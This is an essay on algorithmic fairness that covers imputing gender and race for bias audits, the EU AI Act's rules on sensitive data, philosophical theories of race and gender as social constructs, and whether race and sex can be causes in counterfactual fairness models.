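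Such guesses can still measure some discrimination because people who discriminate are often guessing too. A recruiter reading CVs usually reacts to the gender that a name suggests, without knowing how the applicant identifies, so perceived gender is the better variable for auditing the recruiter's decisions. Similarly, a nonbinary person may suffer the same abuse in the street as a woman if the harasser takes them for one.

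Dong and Wang use the writer Julia Serano's distinction between traditional sexism, which targets women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms and includes transphobia. They claim that imputed gender can validly measure traditional sexism but is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism.

Suppose an employer interviews 147 of 490 men (30 per cent), 98 of 490 women (20 per cent) and 1 of 20 nonbinary applicants (5 per cent). A program that classifies applicants as male or female by name puts ten of the nonbinary applicants in each group. If the one who got an interview is classified as female, the program reports interview rates of 29.4 per cent for men and 19.8 per cent for women. These results show nearly the whole gap between men and women, but not the 5 per cent rate for nonbinary applicants.

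Dong and Wang reserve the word "imputation" for predictions that serve an audit and lead only to conclusions about groups or institutions. They would allow imputation only if it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could. They also recommend defining the target narrowly, such as "perceived gender based on name", and asking recruiters how they read the names instead of using lists that mix sex at birth with self-reported gender. How a name is read also depends on context. Spanish speakers read Juan as a man's name, but in Chinese names written in Roman letters, the same spelling often stands for a character common in women's names.

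In their case studies, imputing gender is easiest to defend for software-generated pictures, because the figures in them have only a perceived gender and no real person can be misgendered. Studies of screen time in films do involve real people, and those that rely on faces ignore the voices and dialogue that audiences also use to judge gender. Identifying the actors and looking up their biographies would probably work better.

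The argument is persuasive, but it uses "illegitimate" very broadly. The word applies both to a scanner that keeps trans women out of a toilet and to a sociologist's estimate of the share of women among authors, and Dong and Wang would permit some uses of the second kind. In practice, calling a use illegitimate means that it needs justification, not that it is banned. Their claim about oppositional sexism is also a little too strong, since they mention that software might detect visible signs of gender nonconformity and so measure some discrimination against it, though it could not find people whose gender isn't visible.

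Another reason not to dismiss all imputation as invalid is that this criticism can serve people who want to weaken regulators. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG against car lenders, companies and politicians who wanted to limit its powers attacked the statistics. Their interest in the outcome does not make them wrong, and assigning everyone the likelier label can exaggerate a gap. An auditor's best defence is to check the estimates against a sample of people who have stated their race or gender.

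### Who may hold the data in the European Union

European companies face a stricter version of the lenders' problem. The "special categories" of data that the General Data Protection Regulation restricts include ethnic origin, sexual orientation, religion and health. The EU's AI Act refers to the same list, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Sex and age are not on the list, so a company can record them under the ordinary rules, but it needs a special legal basis to test for racial bias.

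Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, let companies that develop high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring, process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

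The six conditions remain much as they were. A company may use the data only if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- it limits re-use and protects privacy, for example by replacing names with codes;
- it controls and documents who has access;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
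- it records why it needed them.

The new article extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else built, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that bias can arise in those settings too, for example in tools that score applications for public permits. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes these limits.

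The same regulation postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council intended Article 4a to apply sooner, so that companies could start checking for bias before those obligations take effect.

Some of the conditions will make audits harder. Read literally, the rule about other parties would prevent an outside auditor from seeing the ethnicity column, unless the auditor counts as part of the company's own operation. A company that deletes the data after a correction has to collect them again to check whether the correction lasted. Guessing ethnicity from surnames probably doesn't avoid the conditions, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are also sensitive.

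Article 4a also doesn't specify which ethnic groups to compare. A German lender that wants to check how its model treats people of Turkish descent still has to decide whether to record ancestry, citizenship or birthplace, whether to ask applicants or estimate it from their names, and how to classify someone with one Turkish parent.

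## What it means to call race and gender social constructs

People who disagree about racial data often agree that race is a social construct. The Office of Management and Budget calls its racial categories "socio-political constructs" and requires federal agencies to use them. Some people who want governments to drop such categories also argue that race is an invention. Both sides can use the phrase because it covers at least three claims, which don't all support the same conclusion.

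### Three claims in one phrase

Calling race or gender a social construct can mean three things. The first is that the category exists, or has its present form, because of what people did in the past. The second is that a person belongs to the category because of how other people treat them. The third is that the category could have been different, or might never have existed.

One of these claims can be true without the other. Breeders created the dachshund and could easily have created something else, but a dog is a dachshund because of its ancestry, regardless of how people treat it. A banknote is money only because people accept it, but any large economy would probably have ended up with some kind of money.

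*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* defines social construction mainly by a category's origins and contingency. Historical events, political power or colonial conquest created or shaped the category, and all of this "could have been very different". Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, the paper adds that people who see this can start to demand changes. Someone could accept all of that and still think that ancestry fixes a person's race, as it does a dog's breed.

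The membership claim matters most for a fairness test because it determines what the sensitive attribute, A, is supposed to record. If people are Black because of their ancestry, an auditor could use a family tree to settle a doubtful label. If they are Black because others treat them as Black, the auditor has to find out how others treat them.

### Race and gender as social positions

The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, gives the best-known definitions that make membership in a gender or race depend on how a person is treated. She asks what we need these concepts for, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "woman" or "race", and answers that they should help people understand and fight injustice. On her account, someone is a woman if she meets three conditions.

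1. Other people regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. In her society's dominant ideology, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate.
3. Meeting the first two conditions plays a part in her systematic subordination in at least one area, such as law, politics or income.

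The definition of a man is the same, except that male features and privilege replace female features and subordination. A group is racialised if people take its members' bodies as evidence of ancestry in a particular region, and this helps put them in a subordinate or privileged position. Whites are therefore a racialised group too. Italians, Germans and the Irish were once racialised in the United States but no longer are. Haslanger suggests the word "ethnicity" for groups with assumed common origins but no place in a hierarchy.

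These definitions have some surprising results. A person with Black ancestry whom everyone takes for white would not be Black. In the earlier example of 100 American Indian applicants, the 40 whom loan officers took for white would not be American Indian in that office, though they might be at home. A queen whom nobody subordinated would not be a woman. A trans woman whom everyone around her took for a man would not be a woman either, and many people regard this as a serious fault in the definition.

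Haslanger accepts that some females may not be women in her sense. She does not consider them counterexamples, because she wants a category for people who suffer a particular injustice. She hopes for a day when there are no more women, although there would still be females. She says she will use different words if other people insist on keeping the ordinary ones for something else.

Haslanger's definitions make women subordinate, but only in some area of life, so a fairness test can still be used to check whether a particular lender treats them fairly. Her definitions do make it harder to decide whom to count. Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 females, and that 10 of the females have escaped every kind of subordination, so they are not women under her definitions. If 9 of those 10 got loans, removing them leaves 41 approvals among 90 women, or 46 per cent, which creates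 a gap of about 4 points. Haslanger doubts that many such females exist. Even so, her definitions are better for explaining a gap than for choosing whom to include in the calculation.

### Conferred statuses and moving targets

Sveinsdóttir (2015), who publishes as Ásta, describes a more general theory in *Featured Philosop-her*. She holds that social properties such as being a woman or a waiter are "conferred by subjects under certain conditions". In baseball, for example, an umpire tries to judge where the ball went, but the umpire's call is what makes the pitch count as a strike, even if the umpire misjudged it. Similarly, according to an article from San Francisco State University, people receive a racial status when others perceive them as having some "base property", which might be skin colour in one setting and ancestry in another. The status consists of what other people allow the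 person to do and stop them from doing.

Some of these statuses are official and written down, while others are informal and tacit. A review in The Philosophers' Magazine calls the first kind institutional and the second communal. When someone in the sheriff's office recorded a defendant in the COMPAS data as Hispanic, that defendant acquired an institutional status. If a judge saw the same defendant as a Black man, the judge conferred a communal status. The dataset contains only the institutional status, though the communal one may have had more effect on what happened in court.

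The theory works less well when a disadvantage doesn't depend on how other people perceive someone. Poverty limits what people can do even if their neighbours think they are rich. Similarly, a lending model can give applicants lower scores for living in a mostly Black area even if nobody at the lender perceives them as Black. Other people's perceptions may explain why the applicants live there, but they don't explain the lower scores.

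Haslanger and Sveinsdóttir explain what puts someone in a category, while Hacking was more interested in what happens to people once they are in it. In "Making Up People", an essay in the *London Review of Books*, he calls kinds of people "moving targets because our investigations interact with them, and change them". In what he named the looping effect, experts classify people, the people respond to the classification, and the experts then have to revise what they thought they knew. A diagnosis can change how patients understand themselves and behave, whereas classifying gold has no effect on the gold.

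Looping matters for fairness data because it could make a racial category self-sustaining. But Hacking (2007) also says we have no reason to expect any two cases of making up people to follow the same story. So the looping effect is a reason to check whether a category has become entrenched in a particular case, but it can't show that it has.

### Sceptics and biological realists

Some philosophers reject the idea that race is a real social category. Kwame Anthony Appiah wrote in 1992 that "there are no races", because nothing in the world can serve all the purposes for which people use the concept. On this view, "race" was meant to name biological groups whose members share an inherited character, and since no such groups exist, the word refers to nothing. People would still be treated as members of races, just as courts hanged people for witchcraft although there were no witches.

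Philosophers often list Naomi Zack as a sceptic too, but Spencer (2019), in *A More Radical Solution to the Race Problem*, counts her among the first social constructionists, because she described race as a social construction imposed on biological differences but still real "in the head". The disagreement between sceptics and constructionists is partly about words, since both think that the old biological theory was false and that people suffer because others believed it.

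Michael Hardimon defends a much thinner biological concept, which he calls minimalist race. As Spencer summarises it, a minimalist race is a group that

- differs from other groups in a pattern of visible, inherited features that corresponds to geographical ancestry;
- shares a common ancestry peculiar to its members;
- comes from a distinctive geographical location.

The concept implies no ranking of people and nothing about their character or intelligence. Hardimon (2012) notes that even people who deny that biological races exist widely agree that visible features vary with ancestry in this way. In *Why Social Constructionists Should Embrace Minimalist Race*, Hardimon (2022) argues that constructionists reject biological race only because they equate it with the older, racialist concept.

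Quayshawn Spencer goes further, arguing that the five races in the government's 1997 standard are five "human continental populations" that geneticists have identified: African, East Asian, Caucasian, Native American and Oceanian. His main evidence is that researchers can use Americans' genetic ancestry to predict which race they will tick. One study used 162 genetic markers and predicted correctly for 93.7 per cent of 1,880 people. Another used 326 markers and was right for 99.8 per cent of 2,658 people, and a third was right for 99.3 per cent of 485.

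The figures are impressive, but the last two leave out Hispanic participants, whom the researchers had not asked for a census race. We would also expect such figures if Americans mostly sort themselves by where their ancestors came from. The studies do little to explain why the government wanted five groups, or whether it needed any. The number of groups is partly the researcher's choice, because the usual software looks for as many as the researcher specifies. In the best-known study of this kind, from 2002, asking for six groups instead of five separated out the Kalash, a small people in northern Pakistan. Kalewold (2025), in *Is Race (Minimally) Biologically Real?*, makes a related objection to both Hardimon and Spencer, calling minimalist races "gerrymandered kinds" that lack the explanatory constraints of genuine biological kinds.

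Spencer also infers what the government meant from its decisions. In 1997 it gave Pacific Islanders, about 0.3 per cent of the population, a separate racial category but did not give one to Hispanic Americans, about 12.5 per cent. It also rejected a "mixed race" category as too heterogeneous for health research. Both decisions would make sense if officials wanted biological groups. But in the 1997 standard the government warned against reading its categories as primarily biological or genetic. The 2024 revision weakens the argument further by adding Hispanic and Middle Eastern or North African, neither of which is one of the five populations. Even before the revision, the categories did not match the populations perfectly, since the standard counts South Asians as Asian and the genetic studies group them with Europeans.

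In 2014 Spencer thought that the census meaning of "race" was the only one, but he now argues that the word means different things in different American settings. Police officers go by appearance, so they may treat an American of Melanesian descent as Black. A university that uses the census list would class the same person as a Pacific Islander.

The theories suggest different things to record in column A.

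| View | What "race" refers to | Are there races? | What an auditor would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appiah | Supposed biological groups with an inherited character | No | Which race others believe a person to be |
| Haslanger | Positions in a hierarchy, marked by bodies and assumed ancestry | Yes | How others see and treat a person |
| Sveinsdóttir | Statuses that people or institutions confer | Yes | Who assigned the status, and in what setting |
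| Hardimon | Visibly different groups with shared ancestry | Yes | Appearance and ancestry |
| Spencer | Continental populations on census forms, other things elsewhere | Yes | Whatever "race" means in that setting |

These theories differ less in practice than in philosophy. Whichever is right, an auditor who suspects a lender's staff of discrimination needs to know how applicants appear to the staff, who don't see anyone's DNA. Even Appiah's view, the only one in the table that denies that races exist, gives no reason to stop measuring how lenders treat people they believe to be Black.

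Something can be socially constructed in any of the three senses and still be real. Money, national borders and marriages have a history, depend on how people treat them and could have been otherwise, yet a person can go to prison for crossing a border. Haslanger says that race and gender are both real and social. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that sharply separated races are socially constructed, but continuing debate over whether "race" could describe groups with blurred boundaries and overlapping genes.

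### Racial formation and the designer's dilemma

Critics of fair machine learning mostly take their theory of race from sociology. Michael Omi and Howard Winant use the term "racial formation" for the process by which political contests create and change racial categories. It happens through what they call racial projects, which are efforts both to interpret what race means and to distribute resources along racial lines. A racial project can be racist, anti-racist or neither.

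Benthall and Haynes apply the idea to a Facebook advertising tool that sorted American users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook inferred this affinity from the pages and posts users engaged with, rather than asking for their race, and insisted that affinity was not the same as race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the tool to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian users from housing advertisements. Benthall and Haynes argue that building the tool was a racial project that was neither racist nor anti-racist in itself, but that it let advertisers carry out racist projects.

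Anti-racist projects also use racial categories. Benthall and Haynes argue that the civil rights laws of the 1960s reified the same categories that earlier governments had used to subjugate people. Reifying a category means treating a product of social practice as a fixed property of people, which helps to keep the category in place. The categories did change, but slowly. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage, parents later pressed institutions to recognise their children as mixed-race, and from 2000 the census let people select more than one race.

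Benthall and Haynes describe racial inequality as a cycle. In housing, for example, people classify a family as Black, and estate agents and landlords then steer it towards a mostly Black neighbourhood, where homes gain less value and schools have less money. The children grow up with less wealth and worse credit. Other people notice that Black borrowers have worse credit, treat this as a fact about Black people, and classify the next family accordingly.

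The cycle creates a dilemma for model designers. A lender that ignores race will train its model on data the cycle has produced and refuse more Black applicants. If it uses racial labels to correct this, it relies on categories that Benthall and Haynes consider inherently unequal, and helps reify them even when it uses them fairly. Benthall and Haynes try to avoid this dilemma by having an algorithm find segregated groups without racial labels.

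There is plenty of evidence for one side of the dilemma, that models reproduce racial gaps through proxies such as ZIP code. The other side, that fairness tests help sustain racial categories, rests mainly on theory. Benthall and Haynes admit that their cycle is an oversimplification and that their design's effect on racial politics is a hypothesis that would take a long-term study to confirm.

### Race as an attribute and race as a structure

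*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* argues that datasets hide the fact that race is a relation between groups and a feature of institutions, because they record it as an attribute of each person, much like height. Group fairness metrics then treat the groups as interchangeable. A 10-point gap is the same problem whichever group is behind, and the metrics don't account for how one group came to have power over another.

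The article proposes studying racism instead of race. It cites research by Rashida Richardson and colleagues on 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems had used data that the police produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That was enough to show that these systems were a bad idea, without comparing error rates between racial groups.

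*Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) develops the structural criticism into a test for algorithms. Structural theories hold that racism consists of arrangements that keep some groups below others, whatever anyone intends. The test is therefore whether using an algorithm makes racial inequality worse or better, not whether some statistic is equal between groups.

Car insurance shows why this might matter. Suppose Black drivers cost an insurer an average of $1,200 a year and white drivers $1,000, partly because other people are more likely to sue a Black driver after an accident, a possibility Kassam and Marino mention. If the insurer charges each group its average cost, its predictions are accurate for both. But Black drivers pay $200 more a year, partly because of how other people treat them, and this makes an already poorer group poorer.

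Comparing groups is still useful in this example, since a comparison of average premiums would reveal the $200 difference. The structural theory adds a reason to care about average premiums more than accuracy, and to ask where the difference comes from. Applying the theory requires racial data at least as much as using the parity metrics does, because nobody can tell whether an algorithm has widened the gap between Black and white drivers without knowing or estimating the drivers' race.

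The criticism that datasets treat race and gender as personal attributes is a sound warning to people who interpret the data, but it is less convincing as an objection to having a column for them. A company's payroll lists salary as an attribute of each person, although salaries depend on bargaining power and the labour market, and economists use payroll data to study those influences.

### From "constructed" to "do not use"

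Even if race is a human invention, it does not follow that an honest analyst should leave it out. That conclusion needs the further premise that analysts should use only natural categories, which hardly anyone believes. Citizenship, marriage and debt are all human inventions, and nobody thinks a lender should ignore an applicant's debts for that reason.

None of the three claims supplies the missing premise. The claim about origins shows that officials designed some racial categories for bad purposes, but later officials used much the same categories to enforce civil rights law. The claim about membership is a reason to keep the label in a study of discrimination, because if that claim is right, the label records the treatment being studied. The claim about contingency shows that people could change the categories, but not that leaving a column out of a dataset would change them.

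Three competing conclusions still have serious defenders. One is that we should drop the categories. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow describes a political version of this view, which holds that governments should remove race from most or all of their policies and documents. In 2003 Californians voted down a proposal that would have stopped most state agencies from collecting most kinds of racial data. The columnist George Will wanted race removed from the census. Glasgow notes that supporters are sometimes motivated partly by the hope of undermining other policies, such as affirmative action. So not everyone who wants to drop the categories is mainly worried about reification, though that doesn't refute their position.

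Haslanger urges people to "refuse to be raced", and she wants to end the unequal positions, but she thinks people need words for those positions in order to end them. A government that deleted the words first would leave the positions as they were.

The second conclusion is to keep the categories because people are still treated according to them. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* takes this view. It borrows the phrase "denaturalize without dematerializing" to argue that researchers should stop presenting race as natural but still recognize its effects. It therefore rejects Benthall and Haynes's plan to replace race with race-like groups as "a grave error".

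*Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) argues that a debate changes when people stop naming race. It draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who describes four ways people make racial inequality seem reasonable without saying anything openly racist. They appeal to equal opportunity in the abstract, present segregation as natural, blame a group's culture, or say that racism no longer matters much. Watson-Daniels sees similar habits in fairness research. Papers that begin with racism go on to discuss "bias", and the discussion moves from how to measure a model's racial disparities to whether considering race is fair in the first place.

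The term "colour-blind racism" describes a real pattern, but using it to answer opponents is risky. Someone can object to racial records because a hostile government might misuse them, as governments have in the past, or because they share the French view that official categories lend authority to racial thinking. Calling such objections colour-blind racism doesn't show that they are wrong. Watson-Daniels avoids part of this problem by separating the ideology from intent and by acknowledging that deliberate blindness to race may sometimes be the goal.

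The third conclusion is to redefine the categories for each purpose. This is Haslanger's method, and it also follows from Spencer's view that "race" has several meanings. A study of police stops would classify people's race by their appearance, and a study of university admissions would use the boxes applicants tick.

### Does measuring a category entrench it?

The case for dropping racial labels depends largely on whether using them entrenches race further. Historians have good evidence that states helped to create racial boundaries. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* cites the political scientist Melissa Nobles, who argues that a census sets these boundaries as well as counting the people within them. It also quotes an observation that the 1977 federal categories "permeated every level of government", along with most large companies and many schools.

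This shows that official labels spread from one form to another. It is harder to establish whether they also change how people see themselves and others. Spencer reports some relevant survey results. On the 2000 census, which had no Hispanic option in its race question, 53 per cent of Hispanic Americans described their race only in the form's terms, as White. In a 2002 survey that offered "Hispanic" or "Latino" as an option, 56 per cent chose it. Between 80 and 97 per cent of Arab Americans also ticked White in 2000, although Arab American groups had told the government that its categories didn't fit them.

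Spencer takes these results to show that Americans defer to the government's definitions when they fill in its forms. The results are weaker evidence of entrenchment. After more than twenty years of being told that Hispanic was not a race, most Hispanic respondents said it was their race when given the option, so the form had apparently changed their answers without changing their beliefs. But the government had also been counting Hispanics as an ethnic group all that time, which may have encouraged people to think of themselves as Hispanic instead of Mexican or Cuban, and the survey results are consistent with that too.

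Other research suggests that inequality affects who belongs to a category, which is a different part of the cycle. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans' recorded race could change after they went to prison or received welfare, and a study in Hungary found that people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when they were short of money. These findings don't show that measuring a category changes who belongs to it. Critics have argued that recording errors explain most of the American result.

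Looping probably depends a great deal on the setting, because people have to learn how they have been classified, or an institution has to treat them differently because of it. Nearly everyone sees the race question on a census form, but hardly anyone sees a column of race data that a bank's auditors use once a year and never show to its loan officers. That column seems unlikely to do much to sustain race as a social category. Publishing the audit results is riskier, because readers who see that a group defaults more often, with no explanation of why, may conclude that something is wrong with the group. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* warns that this has happened in health research, where careless use of race has led people to associate particular diseases with particular races.

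A good test would compare similar places or companies that differ only in whether they collect the data. American credit comes fairly close, because the rules for mortgages and most other loans differ in this way, but the evidence covers how lenders behaved, not how Americans think of race. France is a cruder comparison. It has avoided official racial categories for decades, and employers and landlords there still discriminate by race, so a state can't end racial thinking just by declining to count people by race. The discrimination might still have been worse if the state had counted.

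Defenders of measurement can point to a definite benefit to weigh against this uncertain harm. If the Broward County sheriff's office had not recorded race, ProPublica could not have found the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates from the file it obtained. This argument is sometimes overstated, since Richardson and colleagues found serious problems in police data without comparing racial groups. But someone who wants to know whether a model treats Black and white applicants differently needs either their race or an estimate of it.

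The benefit also depends on choosing the right measure. Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of recording race in the United States and found that each gave a different picture of inequality. Self-identification in five categories explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the others. That is a good reason to use it for those outcomes, though not necessarily for others.

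If each study defines race differently, results become hard to compare, and a company could pick whichever definition makes its model look fair. A lender could deal with this by keeping the official categories for comparison with other lenders and adding a second measure suited to its own case, such as the race a stranger would infer from an applicant's name. Benthall and Haynes suggest recording who assigned each racial label, when and in what circumstances, which would help with both measures. Someone who later reads "Hispanic" in the file would then know whether the applicant ticked a box or a clerk guessed.

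## Whether race and sex can be treated as causes in a fairness model

If being a woman consists partly in how other people treat someone, as Haslanger thinks, it is not obvious that being a woman can also cause that treatment. Many fairness models assume that it can, because their designers want to know why two groups fare differently as well as by how much. According to a National Academy of Sciences report on American policing, cited in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), many studies record racial disparities, but there is often little data on whether race influences the police "in a causal sense".

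### A diagram of Berkeley admissions

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. The standard example, which *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) examines in detail, comes from a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. Within departments, however, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

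Two imaginary departments are enough to reproduce these figures exactly.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Easier department | 400 of 800 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Harder department | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Both | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did most to develop these diagrams, draws one arrow from sex to choice of department, another from department to admission, and a third straight from sex to admission. The same model can be written as two equations:

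Department = f(Sex)

Admission = g(Sex, Department)

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, an analyst can imagine that everyone applies to the easier department, then change only the sex on each application form. In the table, the admission rate stays at 50 per cent, so the direct effect of sex is zero. The analyst can also keep the sex on each form the same and give women the men's pattern of applications. Women's admission rate then rises from 35 to 44 per cent, so the indirect effect, through choice of department, accounts for the whole 9-point gap.

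Pearl treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. On that reading, Berkeley's admissions staff did nothing wrong, though one could still ask why the departments women preferred had so few places.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this kind of model into a fairness test. A model passes if it would make the same prediction about a person had they belonged to a different group:

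P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the chance of prediction y when the person stays in their actual group, a, and the right side is the chance of y when the analyst moves them to another group, a′. On both sides, "X = x, A = a" describes the real person, and U stands for background factors that nothing in the model causes. The two sides must be equal for every prediction and every group.

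Kusner and colleagues illustrate the test with a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggression score, plus 1 if they belong to that group, and the insurer charges $100 per point of liking. The calculation for one member of the group has three steps.

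1. **Abduction:** infer the background factors. She has a liking score of 3, so her aggression score must be 2.
2. **Action:** set her race to the other value.
3. **Prediction:** work out what follows. Her liking score would be 2, and she would pay $200 instead of $300.

The insurer fails the test even though it never looks at race. If it knew her race, it could subtract the extra point and charge for aggression alone, which would be counterfactually fair.

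The test holds fixed only what race or sex does not cause, so Berkeley's admissions would fail it. Changing a woman's sex in the model makes her more likely to apply to the easier department and therefore more likely to get in. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of the test that permit some paths, such as the one through choice of department, but then someone has to decide which paths are acceptable. Someone also has to choose the protected attributes, which the definition takes "as a primitive".

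*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any model that passes the counterfactual test also has equal approval rates across groups, and that a trivial change makes any model with equal approval rates pass the test. If this is right, an auditor might be able to avoid causal questions altogether and simply compare rates. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who devised the test, rejects the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

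### The objection from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think such models misrepresent what sex and race are. Their argument starts with modularity, the assumption that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism and that an analyst can alter one while the rest keep working as before. The split between direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption. The analyst got the figure of 9 points by changing where women apply and assuming that admissions staff would still judge applicants exactly as they do now.

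Modularity makes sense when the variables are separate things, such as a thrown rock and the window it breaks, but not when one thing is part of what makes another the kind of thing it is, which philosophers call a constitutive relation. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. A chemist can't remove one hydrogen atom and measure what water does without it, because what remains is a hydroxide ion.

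Their main example is religion. Suppose a researcher wants to know the direct effect of being Catholic on some outcome, apart from any effect of Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection or papal infallibility. An arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" implies that Catholicism exists independently of the Mass and causes it. If that were so, all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a Jewish temple without changing what "Catholic" now means or any of its other effects.

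Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass for years and still be Catholic, and that a researcher could describe such a person to an employer and observe the employer's reaction. But they argue that if every Catholic changed their religious practices, Catholicism itself would be different.

They say the same about sex and mathematics. On their view, part of what it means to be a man in our society is that people associate men with maths and that more men apply to study it. If women applied to maths departments as often as men, "man", "woman" and "maths" would all mean something slightly different, and admissions staff might behave differently, so an analyst can't assume that today's equation for admissions would still hold.

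Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that sex would not need protection if it were only a bodily trait. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Her decision is irrational and unkind, but it isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes make no difference to the rest of the applicants' lives. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from maths, there would be a reason to protect them. So sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong because of the patterns that causal diagrams show as effects of sex, and it is a mistake to set those patterns aside and look for discrimination in what is left.

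Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose using constitutive diagrams in debates about discrimination. These would show the practices, beliefs and regularities that make up a category. People could then argue about which procedures are fair, given what the category is, and ask how its meaning would change if one of its parts changed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not draw such a diagram for sex or race, and they leave open how to tell a constitutive feature from an effect. This is a serious omission because their argument depends on which features are constitutive.

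The earlobe example also shows only that social patterns give people a reason to care about a trait, not that the patterns are part of the trait, as their argument requires. A reason for caring about something need not be part of it. People test drinking water for arsenic because arsenic kills, but the deaths it causes are not part of what arsenic is.

Their argument is most convincing when the imagined change is very large. For example, they consider what effect race would have if Black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. That would transform American society, so today's data are a poor guide to how lenders would then behave. The argument has much less force against a test of one admissions office that changes only the sex on a single application form, because that change leaves society as it is.

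### Which theories of race fit the test

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for an analyst to change someone's race in a model. If races do not exist, as sceptics hold, the analyst has nothing to change. Constructivists keep the concept of race in order to fight injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary race in this sense independently of that purpose. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with treating race as a biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

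Kasirzadeh and Smart rule out the alternatives too quickly. In their example of Nora, a Latina applicant, a sceptic can still ask what a lender would have done if its staff had believed she was not Latina. A constructivist can point out that citizenship is also a social status, and everyone understands what it would mean for Nora to have a different citizenship.

Their worry about similarity is harder to answer, because to judge whether Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, someone has to decide what else about her stays the same. Suppose the lender marks down applicants from her mostly Latino neighbourhood. It might refuse a non-Latina Nora at the same address, but approve one who lived where non-Latina people with her income usually live. Kusner and colleagues would let her address change if her ethnicity caused it, but the analyst then needs to know which of her circumstances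 it caused.

Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers state which theory of race they have adopted, why they chose it, whom they consulted, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. Developers could follow these recommendations and still use the test.

### Causes that nobody can change

An older objection is that race and sex can't be causes because nobody can change them. The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland summed it up in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour took the opposite view in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl complains that the slogan has become dogma in some fields, where researchers aren't allowed to call sex or race a cause.

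The best argument for the Glymours' side is that scientists recognize many causes that nobody can control. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* gives three examples: moving tectonic plates cause earthquakes, heatwaves cause deaths, and being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries. It also notes that doctors once could not change blood cholesterol levels and now can. Cholesterol presumably caused heart disease before doctors had a treatment for it.

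*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* accepts that race and sex can be causes in a general sense, but urges more care when researchers quantify their effects. If a researcher says that a group of white patients would have had a 20 per cent lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean, the claim could be about ancestry, appearance or a whole life lived differently, and each might give a different figure.

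These replies defeat the objection that causes must be things people can change, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is about what "sex" refers to. If it refers to chromosomes, sex can cause a pay gap, with employers' attitudes as one of the steps, because salaries are not part of what chromosomes are. If it instead refers to a social status that includes being paid less, it can't cause the lower pay, which is part of the status itself. The two sides may therefore be right about different variables. An F on an application form is simpler than either variable, and an analyst can easily define its effect on an admissions officer.

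### Changing a signal instead of a person

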